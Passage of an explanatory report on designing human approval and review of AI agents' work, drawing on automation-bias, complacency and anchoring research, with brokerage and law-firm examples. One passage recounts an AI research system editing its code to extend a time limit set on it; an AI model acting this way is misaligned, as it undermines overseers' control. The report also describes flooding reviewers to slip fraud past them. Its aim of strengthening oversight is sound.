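| No more than $475,000 | $468,000 |
| Only with a mortgage condition | No matching clause found |
| Completion after 1 September | 14 September |

The firm should generate the left-hand column from the record the buyers signed. If the agent summarises the instructions itself, it may leave the condition out of both columns, which will then match.

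The agent's own account of its reasoning is also weak evidence. Passi and Singh warn that these accounts are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. An explanation such as "I omitted the condition because the seller prefers cash" might help a licensee understand what went wrong, but it should not replace checking the documents.

The reviewer needs four options: approve, change, refuse and ask the client. Designers often make approval a single click but put refusal behind a form that requires a reason, which pushes busy people towards approving. An approval should apply only to the exact text the reviewer read. If the agent later corrects a date in a letter, the reviewer has to approve the letter again.

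### What makes the agent stop

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help will sometimes fail to ask, a problem that Feng and colleagues raised about approvals. Limits can also fail, as in a case that Passi and Singh recount. In 2024, while testing a system for automating research, the company Sakana AI set a time limit on the system's experiments. When some ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

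The most important triggers therefore belong outside the model, in the tools it uses. The brokerage's email system can refuse to send any offer without a licensee's approval, whatever the agent concludes about the urgency. Fixed rules of this kind suit events that software can detect reliably:

- a price, payment or date outside the client's mandate
- a missing document, or two documents that disagree
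- new bank details, or a new person giving instructions for the client
- a request for a person

Other triggers depend on interpretation, such as a question about what a clause means or signs that a client is distressed. The firm can use a model to detect these, but it should expect it to miss some and read a sample of the conversations that were not escalated.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues against adding triggers to catch everything, since a human reviewer tires and has limited attention. Beyond some point, more escalations make the system less safe because the reviewer examines each one less carefully. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. For example, a fraudster who wants to redirect a buyer's deposit might send a dozen harmless queries on a Friday afternoon, followed by the new bank details. Payment changes should therefore have their own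 queue.

A firm should review the triggers each month. If reviewers approve 99 of every 100 items that a trigger sends them, the trigger is probably too broad, unless the one they reject would have been a disaster.

### When nobody responds

An approval step needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the firm cannot undo the action, the agent has to wait for approval. A rule that lets the agent go ahead if nobody objects within an hour could let an action through because the reviewer was at lunch. That rule is acceptable for moving a viewing, where the worst result is an annoyed seller.

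Doing nothing can also hurt the client. If a seller wants all offers by five o'clock and the licensee is on a train, a cautious system costs the buyers the house. The firm can plan for this without letting the agent send the offer:

1. At noon, the agent finishes the draft and sends it to the licensee, with the deadline in the first line.
2. At one o'clock, it goes to a second licensee who has access to the file.
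3. At two, the system phones the branch manager and tells the buyers that nobody has approved their offer yet.
4. At three, the agent asks the seller's side for more time, in wording that a licensee approved months ago.
5. At five, if nobody has approved the offer, it stays unsent and the firm records why.

The third step matters most, because the buyers can then phone somebody themselves. Firms are likely to leave it out because it is embarrassing.

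Approvals should also expire. If a licensee approves an offer on Monday and the AI agent sends it on Thursday, after the seller has cut the asking price, the offer she approved no longer makes sense.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to redo work or contest its output. A reviewer who can reject a letter but cannot stop the agent has to reject the same mistake every time it recurs. Passi and Singh also warn against leaving staff in a "moral crumple zone", where an employee takes the blame for a failure that the agent's builder or the employer shaped.

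Clients can help find unwanted actions that every reviewer thought were fine. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw a list of the actions an assistant had carried out and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A brokerage could send buyers a similar list each week of their search. The "not sure" answers may be the most useful, because they identify actions that the firm never explained.

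### A law firm that asks the client every time

Garfield.Law, a firm built around approvals, is the first purely AI-based firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first letter through the small claims process up to trial. The SRA announced the authorisation in May 2025 (on 6 May, according to the law firm Dechert). The authorisation took eight months, according to the Law Gazette.

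The SRA reports several conditions and safeguards:

- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose relevant case law.
- The firm has processes to check the quality of work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with greater oversight of claims in the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.
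- The firm carries the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm needs.

The ban on case law is the simplest of these and perhaps the best. Language models sometimes invent court decisions that look much like real ones, so without the ban a reviewer would have to look up every citation. Small debt claims rarely depend on case law, so the firm gave up little to prevent these errors.

The client's approval is a better check on the facts in a letter than on the law. The founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that the system takes the facts from the client, drafts a letter and sends it back for the client to check. A joiner who is owed £3,200 for a kitchen will notice at once if the letter says £2,300 or names the wrong customer. He is unlikely to notice if it claims too much interest or gives the customer too little time to reply. Under California's three conditions, his approval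 would count as a real decision about the facts but not about the law.

The solicitors' supervision has to cover the rest, but its strength is hard for outsiders to judge because the SRA did not say in its announcement how many letters a solicitor reads before they go out, or whether that number changes after the launch phase. Greater oversight at the start is sensible, since nobody yet knows the error rate. The firm should reduce it only after measuring how often the system is wrong, not because a few months have passed without incident.

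Garfield has also said on its website that it won't advise on the merits of a case, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. The client still has to make the difficult judgement of whether to bring a claim, and approving each step does not settle that. The joiner may approve every letter carefully and still lose because the kitchen was defective, after paying court fees that a solicitor might have advised him not to spend.

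The rule that nothing happens without the client can also harm a client who is away. A court can strike out the claim of someone who misses a deadline, so the joiner could lose a good case while he spends a fortnight in Spain. A firm that copies this design needs reminders, a second contact and a solicitor who can ask the court for more time.

The SRA's authorisation shows that the firm's plans satisfied the regulator before launch, but it doesn't show how often the letters are right. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the regulator examined the product, the people involved and the risks, and was continuing "to keep an eye on" the firm.

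An estate agency could divide the review of an offer letter in a similar way. The buyers would check the price, the names and the dates, which they know best. A licensee would check the conditions and the deadlines. The letter would be sent only after both had approved it.

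## Why reviewers miss the errors of AI systems

A licensee can have the buyers' instructions on the screen, enough time and the authority to refuse, and still approve an offer letter that lacks a mortgage condition. Psychologists studied this kind of failure in aviation decades before anyone used language models. Their work and several recent experiments with AI suggest that reviewers catch most slips they can see on the page, but miss most errors that they can find only by applying a rule or testing the work. Reviewers are often confident whether they have caught the error or missed it.

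### Two ways to miss an error

Automation complacency and automation bias are different behaviours. A complacent reviewer has stopped looking closely. She has read 300 booking confirmations without finding a mistake, so she skims the next one and doesn't notice that the viewing falls on a public holiday. A reviewer with automation bias has evidence that contradicts the software but follows the software anyway. When the AI agent lists a flat's service charge as £1,800 and the lease says £2,800, she assumes she has misread the lease.

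Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. An AI agent can fail in both ways. It might tell a saver that an account has no exit charge when it does, or it might fail to flag a message from a client who has just lost her job. In the second case, nothing appears in the reviewer's queue, so the reviewer would have to read messages the system had passed as harmless to find the error.

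*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the founding experiment on complacency, in which 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

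After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so complacency may depend on how predictable a system seems as well as on how good it is.

Participants who only monitored the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. A licensee who approves messages between phone calls is in much the same position as the participants who also had to steer. Setting aside half an hour only for approvals puts a licensee closer to those who only monitored.

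In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and attributed both complacency and automation bias to attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the one that software seems to be handling to those that only they can do. Automation bias depends partly on a similar process, since a reviewer can look at evidence that contradicts the software without taking it in. On this account, complacency is a sensible way to divide attention, but it can lead reviewers to miss errors on the rare occasions when the software fails.

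Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias among both experts and novices, and concluded that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. So a memo telling staff to read every message carefully will probably achieve little.

### Which errors people catch

Reviewers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure labelled on screen as an AI's. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored each worker's last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

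| Error in the figure | Share caught | A similar error in an offer letter |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error, such as swapped digits | 82% | $486,000 instead of $468,000 |
| A figure from the wrong cell of the table | About 77% | The completion date from an earlier draft |
| A figure that broke the rules of the task | 31% | A deadline in calendar days where the contract requires working days |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% judged it properly.

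Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI's suggestion, so their experiment cannot show whether participants missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because they didn't understand the rule. Someone who doesn't understand the rule will miss the error whoever made it. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the errors did not generally slow them down.

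Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure for a firm that loses far more from a missed error than from a needless correction. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75.

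The finished work of an AI agent is harder to check than a single figure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the last two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), even though the instructions had warned them that passing the check did not prove the code correct.

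Most of them had tried to check further:

| How far the checking went | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The person did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work, which would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Asking an AI agent to "double-check the letter" is similarly general. A licensee makes a more specific check if she takes the mortgage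 condition from the buyers' instructions and looks for it in the letter.

In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on screen but did not understand what it meant. This resembles automation bias, although a lack of programming skill could also explain it.

People's confidence was almost useless as a sign that they had missed an error. When they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time was more informative, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A firm will learn more from how long reviewers take than from how sure they feel, though a long review can also mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

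Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between them. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were far harder than others, so the result is at most suggestive. If the pattern holds, the extra care that follows a bad mistake could disappear after a single good result.

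### Whether people check a machine less than a colleague

Unlike those two experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared how reviewers, in this case 1,339 teachers in Greece, treat work attributed to an AI system and to a person. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggested score to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own scores.

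| Suggested score of 5 | Average distance from the fair score, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI system" | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 more for AI |
| Too generous (fair score 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | No significant difference |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought an AI had given it than when they thought a colleague had. Goulas et al. describe this as a 22% larger gap. That figure is the difference, adjusted for the teacher's subject, county and background, divided by the average gap for scores attributed to a colleague. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%.

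Both figures are small compared with the error that remained whether the suggested score was attributed to an AI or a colleague. The teachers could have reached 8 by counting the correct answers, but even when the score was attributed to a colleague, they ended 1.4 points away on average. Some of that gap may reflect their own marking standards, since no group graded the exercise without a suggested score for comparison. Still, the wrong score probably did more harm than the AI label.

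For generous scores, the data are compatible with an AI label making the gap anywhere from 0.4 points larger to 0.6 points smaller, so they do not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, a separate test found that the label mattered more when the score was harsh.

That difference matters for firms that let software recommend refusals. A low score for a tenant or borrower can look rigorous, and the person it harms is not present when it is reviewed. The Sacramento employee who declined the nurse's rental application because of a red number was in a similar position to a teacher reviewing a harsh mark from an AI.

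Choosing sceptical reviewers may help firms catch more errors, but people who say they distrust AI can still defer to it. Beck and colleagues found that, among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the Greek teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh.

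These findings are compatible, because one compares sceptics with enthusiasts and the other describes the average teacher. Teachers can distrust AI on average even if some trust it enough to leave a wrong mark uncorrected. This deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups were uncertain. A brokerage that assigns reviews to its keenest AI user may be choosing someone more likely to miss the AI's errors.

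Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' perceptions of the grader's ability. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers rated the grader's ability after they had graded. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the AI label raised or lowered these ratings when the score was harsh.

### Valuations and the first number a reviewer sees

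A number can influence a reviewer even if she doesn't trust its source. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already seen. In the best-known property experiment on anchoring, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and real estate agents tour a house and appraise it, and gave them different listing prices. Among both the students and the agents, those who saw a higher listing price gave higher appraisals, although a seller's asking price should not affect what a house is worth.

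*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later field experiment with students and professional real estate agents, in which the professionals had an anchoring index of 67%. This means that if one group sees $400,000 and another sees $500,000 for the same house, their average estimates differ by $67,000, which is 67% of the $100,000 difference between the numbers they saw. An index of zero would mean that the number had no effect.

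Suppose an AI agent values a house at $460,000, and a licensee would value it at $500,000 if she hadn't seen that figure. If the AI's figure influenced her as strongly as listing prices influenced the professionals in that experiment, she would settle on about $473,000. Anyone reading the file would see that she had raised the software's valuation by $13,000, which looks like independent judgement. The seller would still start from a figure $27,000 too low.

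Findings about listing prices may not apply to AI valuations, because a licensee might resist a machine's number more than a seller's. The number's precision may matter too. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* summarises earlier research in which more precise prices anchored amateurs more strongly, but extremely precise ones could backfire with experts. Real estate agents may become suspicious of a house listed at €978,781.63. Software can easily produce valuations this precise, so the same figure might put off the licensee but persuade her client.

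### Two hundred messages a day

A brokerage's AI agent drafts 200 messages to clients a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is four. A licensee reads all 200 before they go out. The effect of her catch rate on clients is easy to calculate:

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages caught each day | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Wrong messages that reach clients each day | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4 |
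| Wrong messages that reach clients in 250 working days | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the licensee's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, three times as many errors reach clients. The firm would probably not notice, because it sees only the errors she catches. Her corrections would fall from about 16 a week to eight, but they would also fall to eight if she still caught 80% and the agent's error rate had dropped from 2% to 1%. The manager might therefore conclude that the agent has improved when the licensee has become complacent.

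An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose that 300 of the year's 1,000 errors are typing errors, 300 are facts from the wrong document and 400 break a rule, for example by promising something that only a licensee may promise. At the rates that Beck and colleagues measured, the licensee would catch 601 and miss 399. Rule errors would make up 40% of the errors in the drafts but 69% of those that reached clients. Clients would see well-written messages with few typing errors, so they would have less reason to doubt the content.

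### The case that required review gives false assurance

Some critics think that requiring a person to check an automated system can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Green also argues that these policies create a false sense of security, which encourages governments to adopt algorithms and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm the algorithms cause.

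The first flaw alone does not show that review is harmful. In the brokerage example, a licensee who catches 40% of errors stops 400 wrong messages a year from reaching clients. She does harm only if her presence changes what others do. The vendor may put less work into accuracy, or the firm may give the AI agent more freedom than it would if no one reviewed its messages.

Suppose the brokerage could cut the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.25% by restricting it to wording that a licensee has approved in advance. Without any review, the restricted agent would send clients 0.5 wrong messages a day, compared with 0.8 from the unrestricted agent with a good reviewer and 2.4 with a poor one. Review has therefore left clients worse off if the firm rejects the restriction because "a licensee reads everything", but has helped them if the firm would never have considered the restriction.

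Human review may also falsely reassure clients. The home buyers who told Cotality they would pay extra for an expert's check presumably expect the expert to catch well over 40% of errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. They begin with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over. A licensee who has spent three years approving AI-written comparisons of recent sales may no longer notice a bad one, and a new licensee may never learn to recognise one.

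Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents add to the problem because they produce long records faster than anyone can read them and keep asking for permission. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a vendor treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its model on them, a tired reviewer's approvals could train the model to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next review even less careful. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

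One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They add that AI capabilities are changing too quickly for users to catch up. The programming experiment partly supports both sides. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. But their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right.

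Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem, but they warn that reviewers seldom read explanations in depth and that an explanation can anchor the reviewer's judgment. They also reject the view that better-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that view relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

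The evidence that people lose their skills is weaker than the evidence that they miss errors. One of the findings Mitchell and colleagues cite is reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence that a licensee who has valued houses for 20 years would lose that skill. The argument about fatigue is much better supported, and a firm can act on it without accepting the claim about skill loss.

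### When people trust the software too little

People can also trust algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does better. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others, which found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperformed humans overall. An averse reviewer may rewrite good drafts or abandon a useful tool after one embarrassing error.

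Too much suspicion can cause harm when errors are rare. Of the brokerage's 200 daily messages, 196 are correct and four are wrong. If the licensee needlessly changes 3% of the correct messages, she alters about six a day, which is more than the number of wrong ones. Most of these changes will be harmless, but some may introduce errors.

Professional radiologists show a similar tendency. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information that radiologists received about their cases. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's view as independent of their own, although both were based on the same scan. Agreement between two such opinions is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true when an AI agent and a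 licensee value a house from the same five sales.

Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve the radiologists' performance. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person in the review. A licensee may know that the buyers sounded unsure on the phone, or that the house with the surprisingly low price had flooded. Knowing the clients and the street lets her correct errors that no amount of careful reading would reveal, whereas with only the file the software has already read, she would have to read it better than the software did.

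The findings on radiologists do not disprove complacency, because the radiologists were making a diagnosis with the AI's prediction as one source among others, whereas complacency appears when people have to check a system while doing other work. A licensee could well be too suspicious of an AI valuation, because valuing houses is her own skill, and too trusting of 50 routine messages later that day.

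### From teachers and data checkers to licensees

Most of these participants were not licensees, and none was reviewing an AI agent's messages to clients. Megalokonomou warned against applying the teachers' results directly to other countries and professions. Some differences suggest licensees would do better than the people in the experiments, and others suggest they would do worse.

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than professionals tend to assume. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. So a firm should look for reviewers who know conveyancing or pensions well, and need not worry if they rarely use AI.

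Even 57% leaves many errors, and expertise does not always help. DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors judged a treatment after an AI system had classified the patients. In one, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. They did about as well as lay people in an earlier study. The property experiments on anchoring are the most direct evidence about licensees, and the professionals in them were also susceptible to anchoring.

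Licensees should be more careful than a worker paid £1.95 for the task because they have more to lose. One programmer reported putting in less effort because the tasks seemed low-stakes. A firm can learn almost nothing about the effect of a possible disciplinary hearing from the failure of a £0.75 bonus. But a hearing is a remote prospect on most days, and licensees have more immediate demands on their attention, such as the next phone call.

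Licensees probably find errors harder to notice because they see so few of them. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and in the programming experiment, the agent failed at four of six tasks. Participants were constantly reminded that the system could be wrong, whereas the brokerage's licensee reads 49 good messages for every bad one. The flight-simulator results suggest that people become worse at noticing failures within half an hour of steady automation, and she has been approving messages for months. The teachers also had a list of which answers were correct, and no licensee has one for a letter.

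The pattern of results therefore carries over better than the percentages. Licensees will very likely catch more typing errors than broken rules, do some of their checks badly, and feel sure when they are wrong. To find out whether a particular reviewer catches 80% or 30% of bad letters, a firm has to test her with seeded errors. The earlier calculation for offer letters used an assumed catch rate of 80%, about the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught typing errors. A missing mortgage condition is more like a broken rule, and at a catch rate of 31%, licensees would approve nearly seven in ten bad letters.

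## Staffing the review and testing whether it works

Before a firm tests its reviewers with seeded errors, it should make sure they have enough time to review each message. A licensee who has only thirty seconds can skim a message but can't open the client file and compare the two, which she could do in three minutes.

### How many people the review needs

The size of a review team depends on how many items arrive each day, how long each one takes, how many hours a person can really spend reviewing, and how uneven the flow is. Suppose a proper check of the brokerage's 200 daily messages takes three minutes each:

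200 messages × 3 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours of review a day

Phone calls, meetings and breaks take up part of a reviewer's eight-hour day. If they leave five hours for review, the brokerage needs two reviewers. If each reviewer is away for 30 of the year's 250 working days, the brokerage needs about 2.3 people on the payroll. In five hours, the licensee in the earlier example, who read all 200 messages alone, would have had 90 seconds for each.

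The firm should plan separately for peaks. If 60 messages arrive steadily between five and seven in the evening, one reviewer clears 40 by seven and the last client waits until eight. Moving the second reviewer to a later shift would solve this without hiring anyone. On a Monday with 280 messages, the team needs 14 hours of review time and has ten. The firm should decide in advance which messages can wait until Tuesday, or the reviewers will skim to save time.

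### When volume doubles and staff do not

Suppose the AI agent starts drafting 400 messages a day, still gets 2% of them wrong, and the firm hires no more reviewers. The reviewers now have 90 seconds per message. If they skim everything and their catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, 4.8 wrong messages reach clients each day, six times as many as before. If they instead spend three minutes each on half the messages and leave the rest unread, they miss 0.8 errors in the half they read and all four in the other half, for the same total of 4.8.

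Reading half the messages is still the better choice, because the firm can choose which ones are read. Reviewers can read every message about a price, a deadline or a contract, and let confirmations through unread if they use wording a licensee has already approved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

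The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. A brokerage would have even less warning, because it cannot reverse a message that a client has read. It should therefore track the share of messages that a person actually reviews. The software company's headline measure, the number of completed changes, did not show what share of them people had reviewed.

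Reviewers also feel pressure from colleagues. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of surveyed developers felt more pressure than before to review quickly. One said of his colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

### Three minutes of drafting and eleven hours of checking

Banks face the same pressures. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a hypothetical AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, gave the example to argue that firms are tempted to report the three minutes and leave out the checking.

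If a licensee could write an average message herself in four minutes, and reviewing a draft takes three, the software saves one minute a message, or three hours and 20 minutes a day at 200 messages. The brokerage saves money only if the software costs less than that time is worth.

American Banker also cites Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), in which 34% of bankers chose automation bias as the greatest "human-centric" risk, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and unauthorised AI tools (17%). Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. The question offered only those four answers, so the result doesn't show that a third of bankers consider automation bias the top AI risk overall. On a separate question about the greatest challenge to scaling AI safely, 36% chose model governance and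 validation, but automation bias was not an option.

Hall expects firms to remove the reviewer eventually, because running the agents and paying people to review them costs more than running the agents alone. That is one expert's prediction, though the software company did start approving some changes automatically. Removing a reviewer can be right, as with the minor viewing errors in the earlier example, but it is dangerous if the firm doesn't know which errors she was catching.

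At $60 an hour, the brokerage's ten hours of daily review cost $150,000 over 250 working days. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers stop 800 wrong messages, at about $188 each. The review is worth keeping if the average wrong message would cost the firm and its clients more than that. A manager who has never measured the catch rate knows what the review costs but can't make this comparison.

### Seeded errors

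*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant errors as a test and measure the share that get past both automated monitors and people. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends that firms occasionally plant errors and share the results with the team anonymously.

There is a strong case for seeding errors to measure how well review works, but only indirect evidence that it makes reviewers more careful. In the flight-simulator experiment, people were better at noticing the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, and seeded errors might have a similar effect. American Banker's report of Coney's advice doesn't mention any test of it.

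*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in scientific papers, ten in each, to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to be a useful test because the AI models found the errors easily. Harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. A brokerage that tests its reviewers only with swapped digits will likewise overrate them, so it should also delete an occasional mortgage condition from the test documents.

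A test should count false alarms too, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this by including a clean copy of each paper alongside three with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends first establishing the right answer independently, then introducing one known error.

The brokerage could combine these lessons as follows:

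1. Each day, a licensee outside the review team checks four of the agent's drafts against the client files and corrects any mistakes.
2. She sends the correct versions to the clients, so that nobody waits for the test.
3. She puts one error into each of two drafts, varying the kind and the difficulty, and leaves the other two correct.
4. All four go into the ordinary queue, and the email system blocks them from leaving the firm even if a reviewer approves them.
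5. The reviewer learns the same day what she missed.

The four drafts take the reviewers 12 minutes a day and produce 30 seeded errors in three weeks. The drafts have to come from that day's work, because a message about a house that sold last month would give the test away. Staff should know that testing takes place. The firm should keep seeded errors rare, since reviewers who find a mistake in every fifth message will read more carefully than they normally would.

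### Rotation and second reviewers

Coney also suggests rotating reviews among teams and naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors. American Banker cites no test of either idea. Rotation could help because a new reviewer may question what the usual one has come to expect, but the new reviewer also lacks the usual one's knowledge of the clients. A firm could instead keep reviewers with their own clients and have them switch between reviewing and other work every hour.

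In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The 144 student participants worked on a flight simulation alone or in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted. The students all knew that the gauges were always right.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference, and telling people that they must verify had no significant effect. Training that explained the two kinds of error helped somewhat. People who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

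The pairs in the experiment shared one screen, only the pilot could respond, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a colleague's presence is not a safeguard, but weaker evidence about two licensees who read a letter separately. A second reviewer should work without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and preferably have different knowledge. If neither reviewer knows that the contract counts working days, both will approve the wrong deadline.

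### Making reviewers answerable for accuracy

Telling people that they are accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

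In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets with an imperfect automated aid. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors unless the researchers held them accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment with 93 users of a hiring tool, in which telling them they were responsible for the decision did not help. A sentence about responsibility in a reviewer's job description will probably not change much.

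Money can work if the firm aims it well. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why a sensible person may accept an AI's answer even when she would do better herself. She gains by accepting whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a licensee would be right 90% of the time if she checked, being right rather than wrong is worth $10 to her, counting both reward and penalty, and she would give up $1 to avoid the effort of checking. She gains by accepting any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right without checking it. A firm can move that threshold closer to 90% by making checks easier or by increasing the reward or penalty.

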